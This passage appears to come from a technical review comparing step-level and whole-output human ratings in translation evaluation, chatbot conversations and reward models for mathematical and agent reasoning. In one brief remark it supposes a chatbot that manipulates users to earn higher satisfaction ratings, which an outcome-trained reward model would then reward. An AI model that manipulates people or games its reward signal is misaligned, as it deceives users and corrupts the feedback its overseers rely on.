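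Missing marks are a more likely cause than the weights. The two groups marked only 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment, so many segments must have had no marks. A sum gives all of those segments the same score, while a rater can still prefer one to another. The weights don't seem to be the problem, because Kocmi and colleagues best reproduced the raters' overall scores by treating a major error as 4.8 times as bad as a minor one, which is almost the same ratio as in the formula.

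An attention check in the study supports this explanation. The researchers replaced some words in certain translations with random ones and had the same rater judge both the original and the damaged version. The ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower overall score in 86% of cases but marked more errors in only 54%. Some raters apparently noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking every error. The MQM raters marked the damage more often, and their summed scores were lower for the damaged version in 78% of cases.

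Raters gave these overall scores after marking errors, just as the verdict in the hiring protocol follows the separate ratings, so the scores don't show that a rater can skip judging the parts. The official DA scores, which raters gave without marking errors first, ranked the systems less accurately than the ESA scores did. But different people gave the DA scores, so the marking step may not account for the whole difference.

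The study's evidence on agreement is mixed. Overall scores from the two ESA groups correlated at 0.48, while the new and official MQM scores correlated at 0.28. This comparison gives ESA an advantage, because both ESA groups used the same interface and the two MQM campaigns did not. When raters repeated their work two months later, the ordinary correlation with their own earlier scores was higher for ESA (0.40 against 0.19), but the rank correlation was higher for MQM (0.21 against 0.15). The MQM raters marked an overlapping stretch of text the second time for only 29% of errors.

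Raters took a median of 29 seconds per segment with ESA and 38 with MQM. The average of each rater's median was 34 seconds for ESA and 49 for MQM. Most of the time saved probably comes from dropping the error categories. The researchers had no times for DA, so the study doesn't show how much time raters would save by also leaving out the error marks.

### Later translation campaigns

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) found more support for summed marks. The study compared three groups of raters on English-to-Russian translations by seven systems and a human translator. Each rater group both marked errors and gave overall scores. The last two columns of the table show how many statistically distinct groups the eight translators fell into, where eight means that they all differed significantly from each other.

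| Raters | Median minutes per segment | Errors marked per segment | Groups by overall score | Groups by summed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official 2024 campaign | 0.57 | 0.65 | 2 | 4 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.46 | 3.34 | 6 | 5 |
| Professional translators | 6.31 | 4.66 | 7 | 8 |

The sum separated more translators in two of the three cases. Replacing the official raters with professionals made a larger difference than changing the scoring method, though the professionals also took 11 times as long and used a more detailed form. That form had five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency, which the researchers averaged into an overall score.

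A scoring method can separate systems and still rank them wrongly. The human translation came first by the professionals' overall scores and third by their summed errors, while the reverse was true for the official raters. Popov and colleagues had no independent measure of quality to show which order was right. Kocmi and colleagues did compare both scores with a separate set of ratings, but those were also human error marks.

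Annotators show low agreement with either method. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, examined MQM ratings from the 2023 campaign and ESA ratings from 2025. Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.667, a common minimum for even tentative conclusions, for the MQM scores and nearly all the ESA scores. Almaghout et al. suggest that calculating a score from weighted error counts may add to the disagreement. This is plausible, since a dispute over whether one error is major changes the sum by four points, but the two campaigns covered different languages and texts.

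One exception shows how much reliability depends on the outputs. Agreement on translations into Egyptian Arabic was above 0.90 because about 60% of them were in Modern Standard Arabic, and raters consistently gave those a zero. Such an obvious difference between translations can produce high agreement even if the raters are no more careful than before.

The same case shows a weakness in the summed score. Under the ESA instructions, raters mark a segment in the wrong language as one error and give it an overall score of 0. If that error counts as major, the MQM formula gives the segment −5, which is better than the −10 for a usable translation with two major errors. A special rule could fix this, but someone has to think of it in advance, while a rater who scores the whole segment can respond to problems nobody anticipated.

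Better tools could help raters miss fewer errors. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters marked 1.6 errors per segment with AI assistance and 0.5 without it. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators reviewed and revised marks made by people or automatic systems. Almaghout and colleagues report that revising automatic marks uncovered missed errors. If missing marks explain why summed scores did worse in the 2024 study, this kind of help should improve them more than it improves overall scores.

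Other recent work tries to improve the overall score. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), raters saw up to four translations of the same text at once, marked the errors in each and scored each one. This might help for the same reason that people in Hsee's ice cream experiment judged the servings more sensibly when they saw both cups. When raters saw three translations instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points.

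The smaller disagreement could again be an effect of compression. The best and worst systems were 22.4 points apart on average with one translation on the screen and 18.7 points apart with three, so the gap shrank by about 17% while the disagreement shrank by 15%. The stability of the rankings, which doesn't depend on the scale, barely improved (from 0.802 to 0.813). The time saving is a clearer benefit, because a project could use the time to collect more ratings. But part of the saving may come from less thorough marking, since raters marked 1.5 errors per segment instead of 1.9.

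### Labelling conversations turn by turn

Of these texts, conversations are the closest to what a chatbot's reward model scores. For *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, averaging about 30 turns each. Trained raters judged them in four ways. They rated each chatbot turn from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, rated each whole conversation on the same qualities, and compared conversations in pairs. In the fourth method, ABC-Eval, they answered yes-or-no questions about each chatbot turn, such as whether the chatbot contradicted itself or ignored what the user had just said. A conversation's score on each question was the share of those turns with that behaviour.

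Raters agreed more closely on most of the behaviour labels than on the ratings or choices. The labels were also better at predicting how the students, who were not among the raters, had rated their own conversations. However, Finch and colleagues used regression to fit the weight of each behaviour to the students' overall ratings. The result shows that the labels contain a lot of information about quality, but a plain sum might use it badly. How often a chatbot stated facts, for example, predicted quality poorly, while violations of common sense were among the best predictors.

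The researchers also counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots each method could tell apart with 32 conversations per chatbot, or 32 pairs of conversations for the choices.

| Quality | Behaviour label | Ratings of turns, averaged | Rating of the conversation | Choice between conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5 (contradicts itself) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Emotional understanding | 5 (lacks empathy) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
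| Relevance | 2 (goes off topic) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall quality | no label | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row compares parts with wholes most directly, since raters judged the same quality on the same 1-5 scale in both cases. Averaging the turn ratings distinguished four pairs of chatbots, while rating the whole conversation distinguished one. The table may overstate how well the behaviour labels perform. Their significance test compares proportions of turns, so it treats each turn as a separate observation. Turns from one conversation tend to resemble one another, so the test probably finds too many differences.

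The median time per conversation was 19.9 minutes for the turn ratings, 15.2 for the final set of behaviour labels, 4.4 for choices and 2.8 for whole-conversation ratings. In the time one person takes to rate every turn, seven people could rate the whole conversation, and averaging their scores would cut the noise by 62%. The table doesn't reflect this advantage because it gives each method the same number of conversations. Finch and colleagues think that whole-conversation ratings may be the most cost-effective and robust way to measure overall quality. They recommend behaviour labels for finding a chatbot's specific strengths and weaknesses.

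## Two experiments with human labels on mathematical reasoning

Reward modeling with human step labels goes back to two experiments on mathematics, by DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023. Each compared a PRM trained on people's step labels with an ORM trained on outcome labels. DeepMind found almost no difference, while OpenAI found a clear advantage for step labels. Neither experiment had people judge whole solutions or scored a solution by adding up its step scores, so the results are only indirect evidence about summed ratings.

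### Marking the first major mistake

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems much like Maya's shopping problem. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to imitate human-written solutions, then had it generate 96 solutions to each problem. A program compared each final answer with the answer key. The ORM learned from these outcome labels to predict, after every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer.

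For the PRM, a rater saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a false statement, or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later steps counted as incorrect. In Maya's solution, steps 1 to 3 would count as correct and steps 4 and 5 as incorrect. Each label describes the whole solution up to that step, so the rater doesn't need to decide whether step 5 is sound in itself.

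The researchers gave 91 candidates four solutions each to label, chosen because three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Only 21 candidates got at least three right. For a fifth of the training problems, the researchers then had two raters label each solution, and they dropped anyone who agreed with the other rater less than 75% of the time. That removed four of the 21 raters and about a fifth of the data, leaving 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

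The researchers derived those labels, about six per solution, from a single decision by a rater. If a rater overlooks a mistake in step 3 and marks step 6 instead, the labels for steps 3, 4 and 5 are all wrong in the same direction. The argument that independent errors partly cancel in a sum therefore doesn't apply to these labels.

### Why agreement fell when the answers were right

The remaining raters agreed on the first mistake in 92% of the training solutions that were rated twice, with a kappa of 0.915. Later, pairs of raters checked solutions from the finished systems that had the correct final answer. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a solution was free of mistakes, but kappa was only 0.34.

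Part of the gap comes from how kappa corrects for chance agreement. A rater looking for the first mistake can choose any of about six steps, or none, so two people guessing would rarely match and kappa stays close to the raw percentage. The later check had only two possible answers, and "free of mistakes" was by far the more common, so raters would often agree by chance. A kappa of 0.34 with 87% agreement implies that chance agreement was about 80%.

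Uesato and colleagues had also dropped raters for disagreeing on the same solutions used to calculate the 92%, which inflates that figure. They think the effect is small because the raters divided fairly cleanly into good and poor ones.

But the rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain the low kappa. For the system with the most faulty reasoning, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. Mistakes were fairly common for that system, yet its kappa is about 0.25 if the two raters flagged solutions equally often.

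Uesato and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that solutions with wrong answers often contain a clear mistake, while any mistakes in solutions with right answers tend to be subtle. One problem was to find how many masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and correctly answered 12. The statement is false, but a rater could reasonably treat it as a slip of wording. One rater rejected a solution that the researchers would have accepted, because it had a blank line before the final answer.

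A program with an answer key can reject wrong answers, so human labels would add the most when the answer is right but the reasoning may be bad. Raters often disagreed about these solutions, and did so more than for other solutions.

### Almost no difference on school problems

To answer a test problem, each system generated 96 solutions. Under majority voting, it gave the most common final answer. With a reward model, it added up the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer, chose the answer with the highest total, and returned the best-scoring solution with that answer. The table gives two error rates. Reasoning error is the share of solutions with correct final answers in which raters found a mistake, averaged over the two raters. The low end of its range counts only solutions in which both raters found a mistake, and the high end counts those in which at least one did.

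| System | Wrong final answers | Reasoning error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Selection by the ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Selection by the PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning and selection with the ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Reinforcement learning and selection with the PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

Selection by either reward model was far better than majority voting, but the two reward models were nearly equal. The PRM's lead in final answers is about nine problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. Its lead in reasoning is even less certain, because raters checked only about 200 solutions per system, so 3.5% and 4.4% are roughly seven and nine solutions. Both raters found a mistake in the same solution only about once per system.

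The two reward models also weren't independent. Because there were so few human labels, the researchers started the PRM from the trained ORM and trained it further on the 1,560 labelled solutions. The comparison therefore shows how much a small set of human labels adds to a model already trained on hundreds of thousands of automatic answer checks, not how well a model would do with human labels alone.

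In reinforcement learning, the ORM performed very slightly better than the PRM. With the ORM, the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions and trained the language model to imitate it. With the PRM, they generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. The PRM method rewards each step on its own, so an extra step can't raise a total.

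All five systems started from a language model trained on human-written solutions, which already gave some guidance about the steps. Without that training, outcome labels led to worse reasoning. When a model given only five worked examples was rewarded directly for right answers, 12.4% of its solutions with right answers contained mistakes, even with the ORM choosing the solutions. Using the ORM's scores as the reward cut this to 5.5%.

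The absolute error rates are now only of historical interest. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports baseline results on 50 GSM8K problems, and even a small 7-billion-parameter model got 46 of them right.

### How outcome labels taught a model about steps

The ORM's scores worked better as a reward than the answer checks it was trained on, probably because it had learned to recognise bad steps. Uesato and colleagues found that, on a separate set of 162 solutions, the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels, which it was trained to predict, only 77% of the time.

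Some of this would happen with any reasonable model. The outcome label for Maya's solution is "incorrect" at every step, even though the first three steps contain no mistakes. But the line "4 × 3 = 12" also appears in many successful solutions, so an ORM trained on enough of them will predict success after it. That prediction matches the person's label rather than the outcome label.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also held when the researchers looked only at last steps. At that step, the labels differ only when the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, so the ORM must have marked down some of these solutions. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the correct answer.

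Given enough examples, one label for a whole output can therefore teach a reward model about the output's parts. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. In other domains, a bad step can improve the outcome label. For example, a chatbot that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, and an ORM trained on those ratings would learn to reward the manipulation.

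### 800,000 labels on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and almost 50 times as many labelled solutions. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems, and built their main models from GPT-4. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Raters labelled each step until they reached the first negative one. A positive step was correct and made progress. A neutral step was either ambiguous, or correct and easy to check but made no progress. Anything else was negative. Unlike a right-or-wrong label, these rules distinguish useful steps from filler. The raters knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to steer them towards one method.

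To join the project, raters had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed more test questions into the work and removed raters whose labeling quality fell too far. These checks measured agreement with the researchers, but the paper doesn't report how closely raters agreed with one another, so the reliability of its labels can't be compared directly with DeepMind's kappas.

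For most of the labelling, the researchers had the current PRM score many solutions to each problem and sent raters the highest-scoring ones whose final answers were wrong. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so the labels were likely to be useful for training. They retrained the PRM after each of ten rounds. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions were correct, although 73% of the individual steps were.

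This choice probably also affected how often the raters erred. A rater who knows that the final answer is wrong knows there is a mistake to find. The DeepMind raters agreed well on solutions with wrong answers and poorly on those with right answers, which are scarce in PRM800K. But a reward model had already scored OpenAI's wrong solutions highly, so their mistakes may have been harder for people to spot.

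For the test, the generating model produced up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems that the reward models had not seen in training. Each reward model picked one solution per problem, and a program checked the final answer of that solution. The researchers ran a smaller test on 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics competition exams, with 100 solutions per question.

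| Method | MATH problems solved | Recent exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| ORM | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The PRM solved 29 more MATH problems than the ORM, and its lead grew as the number of solutions to choose from increased. An answer key is a better standard than those in most of the translation studies because the raters' tastes can't influence it. But a problem still counts as solved if faulty reasoning happens to reach the correct answer, and unlike DeepMind, OpenAI didn't have people check the reasoning in the chosen solutions.

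The two models were trained on less comparable data than they were tested on. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly generated solutions per problem, roughly ten times as many as the PRM, while the PRM was trained on solutions selected for their difficulty. Lightman and colleagues estimate from a smaller experiment that this kind of selection made labelling 2.6 times as efficient, so some of the PRM's lead may come from better examples. They added the PRM's solutions to the ORM's training data, but this didn't help.

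### The same solutions with different labels

To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem. Buying that many human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM stood in for the raters. The same solutions received labels in three ways:

- The large PRM labelled each step, up to the first wrong one.
- The large PRM labelled the whole solution as correct or incorrect.
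- A program labelled the whole solution by checking the final answer.

The step labels produced the best reward model at every amount of data. The large PRM's whole-solution labels came next, ahead of the answer checks. The researchers attribute the gap between these two kinds of whole-solution label to lucky solutions, which answer checks wrongly accept. They consider the large PRM's labels the fairer baseline, because MATH problems may produce unusually many lucky solutions.

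This is the strongest evidence in either experiment that step labels can train a better reward model, since the solutions were the same and the labels came from the same source. But the whole-solution labels were derived from the large PRM's step scores rather than from a holistic judgment. Lightman and colleagues counted a step as wrong if the large PRM assigned it more than a 20% chance of being wrong, and counted a solution as correct only if every step passed. The resulting label did not show where a mistake occurred.

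The experiment therefore measures the value of knowing where the mistake is. It can't show whether people make fewer errors rating steps or judging whole solutions, because both kinds of label contained the large PRM's errors.

Those errors may have damaged the whole-solution labels more than the step labels. If the large PRM wrongly rejects step 8 of a flawless ten-step solution, the small PRM still gets seven correct labels before the wrong one, but the small ORM gets a single label that marks the whole solution as bad. If the large PRM wrongly rejected 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, about 18% of flawless ten-step solutions would get the wrong overall label. A person judging the whole solution might forgive one doubtful line or overlook a real mistake.

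### Credit assignment

Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to easier credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of an output caused its success or failure. If a ten-step solution is labeled only as wrong, the mistake could be in any step. An ORM can narrow this down only through training on many solutions, where some steps turn up mainly in failures. A PRM's labels might show directly that the first six steps were fine and the seventh was not.

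The difference is largest on hard problems. If 95% of a model's solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that one more is wrong conveys only 0.07 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, learning its position conveys another 3.3 bits. On easy problems, outcome labels vary more, so the ORM gets more information from each one.

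Credit assignment may also explain why the two experiments disagree. In OpenAI's small-scale results, a reward model trained on a small number of solutions with step labels did about as well as one trained on a large number with outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison DeepMind made. Step labels had a clear advantage when both models were trained on similar amounts of data. The DeepMind problems were also easier and their solutions shorter, so the ORM had fewer steps in which to locate a mistake. The experiments differed in too many ways to say how much each factor contributed.

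Some theoretical work suggests that credit assignment is a smaller obstacle than it seems. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) studied learning from only the total reward for each sequence of steps, by finding step rewards that add up to those totals. They proved that, if the data cover the relevant situations well enough, this is no harder than learning from the true step rewards, except for a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

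That factor can still greatly increase the number of examples needed. In their bound, the error grows with the number of steps to the power 1.5 and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. All else equal, doubling the number of steps could require eight times as many examples to keep the same guarantee. The bound is a worst case, so the number actually needed may be much lower. The theorem also concerns how well the learned rewards predict a model's average total, which doesn't require them to identify the faulty step.

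In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to estimate the chance of a mistake after each step, using only final-answer labels. They first used the highest of these estimates as the estimate for the whole solution. The model soon learned to make useful predictions only after the last step, when it had all the information it needed to judge the solution. It had become an ordinary ORM and could miss the faulty step, so the researchers had to use a smoother rule that gave every step some weight.

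### Why first-mistake labels can't test a sum

Stopping at the first mistake is useful in an experiment because it limits how step labels differ from accurate whole-solution labels. For a correct solution, both show that every step is right, and for a wrong one, the step labels add only the position of the first mistake.

But adding up labels of this kind makes no sense. Under DeepMind's scheme, the total is the number of correct steps before any mistake, which is a poor measure of quality. A ten-step solution that first goes wrong in step 9 scores eight, while one that goes wrong in step 3 scores two, though both may give the wrong answer. A flawless five-step solution scores only five, so it would rank below the ten-step solution that failed near the end.

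OpenAI's raters labeled the steps one at a time, but the labels for each solution end at its first mistake, so their sum can't distinguish a solution with one small slip from one with repeated mistakes. The labels also can't show whether a rater's later scores would have cancelled the errors in earlier ones.

First-mistake labels suit solutions that don't backtrack. If a model makes a mistake in step 3 and corrects it in step 6, DeepMind's scheme would still mark everything from step 3 onwards as incorrect, and OpenAI's raters would stop before reaching the correction.

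Neither team tried to score solutions by a sum. After the last step, DeepMind's PRM estimated whether all the steps were correct, which is already a score for the whole solution. OpenAI's PRM judged each step separately, and the researchers multiplied its estimates. Multiplying can rank solutions differently from summing. Suppose one ten-step solution has nine steps with a 99% chance of being correct and one with a 10% chance, while every step of another has an 85% chance. The first solution, which probably contains a mistake, has the higher sum (9.01 against 8.5) but the lower product (0.09 against 0.20).

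Descriptions of the experiment sometimes obscure this difference. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions and didn't train the generating model on its scores. But OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes the method as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which sounds like adding up points. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward as a sum of step rewards and cites the same experiment, which provides no evidence that such a sum would work for either choosing solutions or reinforcement learning.

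### The missing human verdicts

Neither experiment asked people to judge whole solutions, or to choose the better of two, without marking any steps. Lightman and colleagues mention that people could supply the labels for an ORM, but they didn't collect such labels.

It is hard to guess how well such verdicts would have done. If raters search for a mistake anyway, they could write down its position with almost no extra effort. But if nobody asks them to point to a mistake, they may take shortcuts and accept solutions that look tidy. The DeepMind kappa of 0.34 doesn't settle this, because those raters also had to look for a faulty step before a solution counted as flawed.

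Differences in how often people mislabel steps could matter a great deal. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) randomly flipped some of the step labels in PRM800K and trained PRMs on the result. A discriminative PRM, which predicts a label for each step directly, as OpenAI's does, was highly sensitive to the flipped labels. A generative PRM, which writes out its checks as text, was less affected in mathematics. The advantage of knowing where a mistake is could therefore disappear if people often mark the wrong step.

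A direct test would use the same solutions and the same total rating time for each method. Some raters would mark the first mistake, while others would only say whether the solution is correct. Neither group would be given the final answer, because most tasks that depend on human ratings don't have one. Experts would grade the solutions beforehand, and many should have right answers but faulty reasoning, since those were the ones the DeepMind raters disagreed on.

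## Later tests of step labels in mathematics and agent tasks

Human step labels are so expensive that most projects after PRM800K used models to label steps instead, and some trained on outcome labels alone. Their results give a better idea of how accurate human step labels are and whether a reward model needs them.

### How often experts agree on the first mistake

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. It contains 3,400 solutions by open models: 400 for GSM8K's school problems and 1,000 each for MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half the solutions in each group reach the right final answer.

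The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam for the job. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions for which no three annotators gave the same label.

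The middle columns of the table show how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that remained. The last column gives the share of solutions with right answers in which the experts found a mistake.

| Problems | Agreement on flawed solutions | Agreement on sound solutions | Right answers with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
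| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The first three experts all agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, or about 46% if the discarded solutions are counted. Some of the disagreement may come from different standards rather than carelessness, since the instructions count a missing justification as a mistake and mathematicians can differ over how much justification a step needs. Experts also have more ways to disagree about a flawed solution than a correct one, because they have to pick the same step to agree.

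Outcome labels also get worse on hard problems. An answer check would approve every solution counted in the last column, because these solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning. On Omni-MATH, they make up slightly more than half of the solutions with right answers. The solutions come from open models available in 2024, so newer models may produce such solutions less often.

### People, judging models and sampled continuations

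Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained reward models on step labels from three sources. The first was human annotation, in the form of 264,000 examples from PRM800K. The second was a large language model that judged every step of 860,000 solutions. The third was estimation from sampled continuations, a method that requires only an answer key.

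To label step 4 of Maya's solution this way, a model reads the solution through step 4 and writes eight different endings, and a program checks their final answers. The step counts as correct if at least one ending reaches 28 dollars. A softer version labels the step with the share of endings that succeed.

An ending may correct a wrong step, such as 50 − 22 = 38, and reach the right answer, in which case the step is labeled correct. On a hard problem, all eight endings may fail after a sound step, which is then labeled wrong. If each ending has a 10% chance of success in both situations, the wrong step is labeled correct 57% of the time, because at least one of the eight endings succeeds, and the sound step is labeled wrong 43% of the time. Requiring more successes would catch more wrong steps but also reject more sound ones, and Zhang and colleagues got the best reward models by requiring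 just one.

More endings would make the estimate more reliable but no more valid, because the estimate measures a particular model's chance of eventually succeeding rather than whether the step is correct.

The table compares the reward models on two tests. The best-of-8 score is the percentage of picked solutions with the right answer, averaged over seven problem sets. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions, where the model must identify the exact step containing the error, and accuracy on sound ones. It is low if either accuracy is low.

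| Source of step labels | Examples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (older public dataset) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampled continuations (new dataset) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The human labels produced the best detector of mistakes from the fewest examples. This is only indirect evidence that these labels were more accurate, because people had labelled different solutions to different problems. Comparing the judging model's labels with the new continuation labels is fairer, because both covered the same 860,000 solutions. The judging model's labels did better overall but worse on GSM8K.

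The best-of-8 scores are close together, and none of the four reward models beat majority voting, which scored 66.2. Zhang and colleagues note that this test penalises a reward model for rejecting a right answer reached by bad reasoning, so they tested reward models separately on ProcessBench solutions of this kind. The model trained on human labels found the mistake in 38.2% of them, averaged over the four problem sets, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on the older continuation dataset. Human labels therefore seem to help most where checking the final answer can't reveal the mistake, even though DeepMind's raters had trouble agreeing about such solutions.

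Combining two automatic sources of labels worked better still. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the judging model and the continuations located the first mistake at the same step. A reward model trained on the filtered data scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a model of the same size trained on human labels. The filter probably works because the two methods tend to make mistakes for different reasons, so they seldom agree on a wrong label.

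General-purpose models have also overtaken the reward model trained on human labels. In the original tests, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training for the task. Some of the remaining gap may come from errors in the experts' labels, which Zheng and colleagues think are more likely on the hardest problems. For mathematics, these scores weaken the case for paying people to label training data, though researchers still needed expert labels to test the models.

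### Labelling the steps of a search agent

The steps of an agent that searches for information are harder to call right or wrong than a line of algebra. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) trained a reward model for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A language model, QwQ-32B, labelled 109,664 steps as good or bad. Its instructions were to label a step bad unless it made a verifiable contribution, so a step that only restated the question was bad. Unlike labels that stop at the first mistake, these covered the whole attempt, because an agent can recover from a poor search by trying a better one.

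The researchers labelled 50 attempts themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps. They don't report a kappa, but if they called steps good as often as QwQ-32B did across the dataset (64% of the time), chance agreement would be 54% and kappa about 0.65.

Claude Opus 4.7 then relabelled a sample of 500. Its kappa with QwQ-32B was 0.61 overall, with 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning. These figures measure how consistently the two models applied the same rules, not how closely either matched people, and two models can make the same mistake. QwQ-32B's instructions included the correct final answer, which made the answer steps easy to check. Kim and colleagues say agreement on reasoning was low because deciding whether a thought adds anything new and useful is subjective. Only about 50 of the 500 were reasoning steps, so 0.12 is a rough estimate.

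The step labels improved the finished agent slightly. With them, it answered 34.5% of questions exactly right, compared with 32.7% when the researchers chose its training examples by final answers alone. The benefit depended on the weight given to the step scores. At a somewhat higher weight, the agent got 31.4% right, worse than with no step scores.

### Good reports from poorly rated steps

For *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), 17 people compared agents that search the web and write long reports. They saw two agents' reports on the same question and voted for the better one. They could also approve or disapprove of individual steps and of passages in the reports. Votes on 176 questions produced this ranking:

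| Agent | Rank by report | Steps approved | Passages approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 1 | 74.7% | 88.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 2 | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Simple DeepResearch | 3 | 90.3% | 78.9% |

The rates for passages are based on the assumption that two headings in the paper's table of vote counts are swapped, because the published approval rates for steps match only the counts listed under passages.

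GPT Researcher produced the best reports but had by far the lowest approval for its steps. The researchers think this is because of how the steps were shown to people. GPT Researcher runs several agents in parallel, and the messages describing its steps were loosely ordered and often vague, while Simple DeepResearch displayed its thoughts and actions in detail. If so, people may have judged the messages accurately, but the ratings would have a validity problem because the messages were a poor guide to the work behind them.

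The steps could also have actually been worse. An agent may follow many useless leads and still collect more good material than one that follows fewer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show people the same run twice, once with brief messages and once with detailed ones. Any change in approval would have to come from the presentation, because the work would be identical.

The approval rates for passages fit the ranking better, as the agent ranked last had the lowest rate. People may find it easier to recognise a good piece of a report than a good step towards writing one. But three agents are too few to establish a pattern, and the ranking is uncertain. The researchers gave four questions to several people, whose votes between the first and third agents split evenly on three questions and 60 to 40 on the other.

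### Whether outcomes contain enough information

If people can't judge steps well, outcome labels might be enough. The theorem by Jia and colleagues gives some support for this, since it shows that learning from outcomes takes only polynomially more data, but it depends on how well the training data cover the relevant situations. Roughly, a situation that a model under consideration would often reach must not be too rare in the data. If a new model reaches a certain half-finished argument in 20% of its attempts but only 1% of the training examples contain it, the argument is 20 times as common in the attempts as in the data, and the guarantee weakens as such ratios grow. Jia and colleagues conclude that when coverage is good, any advantage of step labels probably comes from weaknesses in the training algorithms.

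Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a much less favourable result for long chains of steps. Later steps blur the effect of an early one, because a good start can be spoiled and a bad one repaired. Let η (eta) be the largest share of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step that can survive each later step. If every later step has a 5% chance of turning a sound partial solution into an unsound one, and the same chance of the reverse, η is 0.81. To tell from outcomes alone whether a step was good, a learner needs at least

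number of outcomes = (1 − ε)² / (η^k × D)

Here k is the number of steps between the step in question and the end, D measures how much the situation right after a good step differs from the situation right after a bad one, and ε is the acceptable error (the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss). In the table, D and ε are both 0.1.

| Steps before the end | Outcomes needed if η = 0.9 | Outcomes needed if η = 0.7 |
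|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 10,000 |
| 40 | 550 | 13 million |

Sampling many endings from the same point doesn't help much either, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If their outcomes correlate at 0.25, Emadi's analysis implies that even a very large number of endings would give no more information than four independent ones.

The two theorems are consistent because the coverage ratios in Emadi's setting grow exponentially with the number of steps, which violates the condition that Jia and colleagues' theorem requires. The lower bound is probably too pessimistic for a reward model built from a language model, because it applies when outcomes are the only evidence about whether a step is good. A language model can already calculate that 50 − 22 is 28, and it can apply what it learns about late steps to early ones.

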